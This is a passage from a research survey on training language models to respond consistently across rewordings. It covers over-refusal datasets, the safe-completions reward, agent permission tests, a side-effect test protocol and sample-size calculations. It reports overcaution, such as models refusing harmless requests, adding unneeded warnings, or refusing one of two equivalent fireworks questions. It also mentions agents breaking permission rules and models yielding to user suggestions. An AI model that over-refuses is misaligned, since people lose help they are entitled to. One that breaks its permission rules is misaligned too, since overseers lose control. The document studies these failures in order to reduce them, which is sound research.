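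Both halves of the method seem to matter, since every version of Crome with tied pairs did better than the version without them. Crome did worse in some comparisons, such as on difficult chat examples with a different way of scoring replies, where it reached 65.8% and RRM reached 69.2%. Joshi and He's objection still applies, because the reward model is trained only on the qualities that the language model listed.

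Work in 2026 has concentrated on the invariance half of the problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model and reports scores that depend less on length and flattery. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the style of the preferred reply, then measures how much its scoring lead over the other reply changes and whether the preference flips. A reward model that ignored both quality and style would also look stable by that measure.

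### Harmless requests with cautious answers

For refusals, each different-meaning pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. In the experiments described earlier, training on matched harmless requests reduced over-refusal, and so did training on refusals that give only reasons. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger collection of 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, in 44 categories.

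The researchers extracted the people, objects and ideas from harmful prompts and had one language model write harmless requests using them. A second model judged whether each request was harmless, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of several other models refused it and it passed a final check for harmlessness. People also checked the 1,100 test requests.

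Each training answer distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, answers the safe one in detail, explains the risks of the other, and ends with a summary and a caution. The table shows the results of adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones. The score is the "useful safety rate", which counts safe partial answers as successes on both harmful and harmless requests.

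| Training of Llama-3-8B | AdvBench (harmful) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) | OR-Bench (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 100% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| With FalseReject | 100% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning examples | 17.1% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| With FalseReject | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

In the first comparison, over-refusal clearly fell and the model did not become less safe. The improvement was about twice as large on FalseReject's own test as on OR-Bench, so part of it depends on the style of the requests.

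The near-perfect scores in the last row are harder to interpret, because a model that gave the same kind of cautious partial answer to every request would score 100% in all four columns. Such a model would be much more useful than one that refused everything, but it would still be excessively invariant, because it would give unnecessary warnings to people with plainly harmless questions. To rule this out, a tester would have to count full answers, partial answers and refusals separately.

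### Judging the reply instead of the prompt

OpenAI's safe-completions method avoids sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two wordings of a technical question about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Both asked for the same information, so at least one of these responses must have been wrong.

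During reinforcement learning, the new method gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and uses the reward

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes safe alternatives and clear reasons for refusing. The following scores are invented to show the effect.

| Request | Bare refusal | General, safe information | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
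| Dangerous in detail | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

A model can't maximise the reward by replying to everything in the same way, because a bare refusal is never the best choice and the best reply differs between the two requests. The two fireworks questions would have nearly the same best reply, because the same details are dangerous in both. The method still takes some account of intent. If a user states a clear wish to do harm, OpenAI's policy calls for refusing even general information that it would otherwise allow.

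Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, one with safe completion and the other with refusal training. Reviewers compared replies to 2,000 real prompts and rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training reply more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking also did better than o3, although those models differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal acts, though its failures tended to be less severe.

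These averages don't measure whether two wordings of a question get equivalent replies. The method also depends on scoring models, whose scores may also vary with wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, leaving the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged and trying to make refusals more constructive.

For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the important difference may be a single action. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) take a run in which a simulated robot did something unsafe, return to the step that caused it, and ask the model for a safe alternative. The two examples in the training pair then differ only at that step. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the trained model completed about ten times as many tasks safely as the untrained one.

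*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests an agent when its permissions are narrowed and when they are widened. Training reduces the agent's reward whenever it breaks a rule. With permissions narrowed, the agent finished its task within the rules in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training on the task alone. With permissions widened, it also did more authorised work than before training, which would not have happened if it had only become more cautious.

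### A test protocol

Each side effect needs its own test, because the same behavior can make a model pass one test and fail another. Developers can run the following five tests on any model before and after training it for invariance.

| Test prompts | Warning sign after training | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same meaning | Answers still differ, or differ more often | Undue sensitivity |
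| Pairs with different right answers | The model repeats its old answer more often | Excessive invariance |
| Harmless requests, with and without the trained wrappers | Refusals rise mainly inside the wrappers | The wrapper has become a refusal trigger |
| Questions with correct and incorrect user suggestions | The model accepts fewer correct suggestions | Over-correction |
| Rewordings of kinds held back from training | Consistency rises only on the trained kinds | Narrow stability |

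Accuracy alone is a poor score for pairs with different right answers, because a model may change its answer in response to an edit and still get the new question wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes one number in a maths problem and counts how often the model still gives the original answer, which measures failure to respond to the edit more directly. For models that output a score, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring the average change in score after a paraphrase and how often a true caption scores higher than an edited false one, where 50% is chance.

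Some of the wrapped requests should have wrappers that change the correct response, such as one that reveals a plan to poison someone. Otherwise a model that ignores every wrapper will get a perfect score.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes user suggestions that change a right answer to a wrong one from those that change a wrong answer to a right one. A second model invents convincing support for a wrong answer when the tested model starts out right, and for the right answer when it starts out wrong. Because the support is made up in both cases, this measures how readily the tested model changes its answer, not how well it judges evidence. Testing its judgement also requires varying how reliable the source is, as Shapira and colleagues did.

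*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) shows how to run the last test. It trained models on some prompt formats, using the majority answer as the target, and found that agreement also improved on formats held out of training. Following Joshi and He, a tester should also hold out some kinds of meaning-changing edits, since a model may detect a swapped drug but miss a changed dose.

### How many prompts a test needs

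Suppose a developer wants to detect a five-point drop, such as a fall from 95% to 90% in harmless requests answered. The most efficient design sends the same prompts to the model before and after training. Let b be the share of prompts on which the model gets worse and c the share on which it gets better. The drop is d = b − c, and the variance of the change on a single prompt is b + c − d². The number of prompts needed is about

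n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( b + c − d² ) / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size d.

| Gets worse | Gets better | Prompts needed for a five-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 149 |
| 6% | 1% | 212 |
| 10% | 5% | 463 |
| 20% | 15% | 1,090 |

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how often replies change for unrelated reasons, which a developer can estimate by sending the prompts to the untrained model twice. Using different prompts for the two models usually takes more prompts. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would then require 683 prompts for each model.

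By this formula, the 86 XSTest prompts that Irpan and colleagues used could reliably detect only drops of about eight points or more, even if the model improved on none of them. About 500 prompts per test is a reasonable starting point.

Two complications raise the number of prompts needed. Five rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so the developer should count questions rather than rewordings. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, also have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false alarm. Limiting each test to a 1% rate lowers that chance to about 5% but takes about 50% more prompts, or 690 in the third row.

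An expert could write 500 pairs in about 8 to 25 hours, based on the one to three minutes that most of the edits by Gardner and colleagues took. Language models write faster, but when researchers asked them for small edits that changed a medical diagnosis, only about a quarter of the attempts were valid. At that rate, 500 valid pairs would require about 2,000 drafts, and someone would have to check them all.
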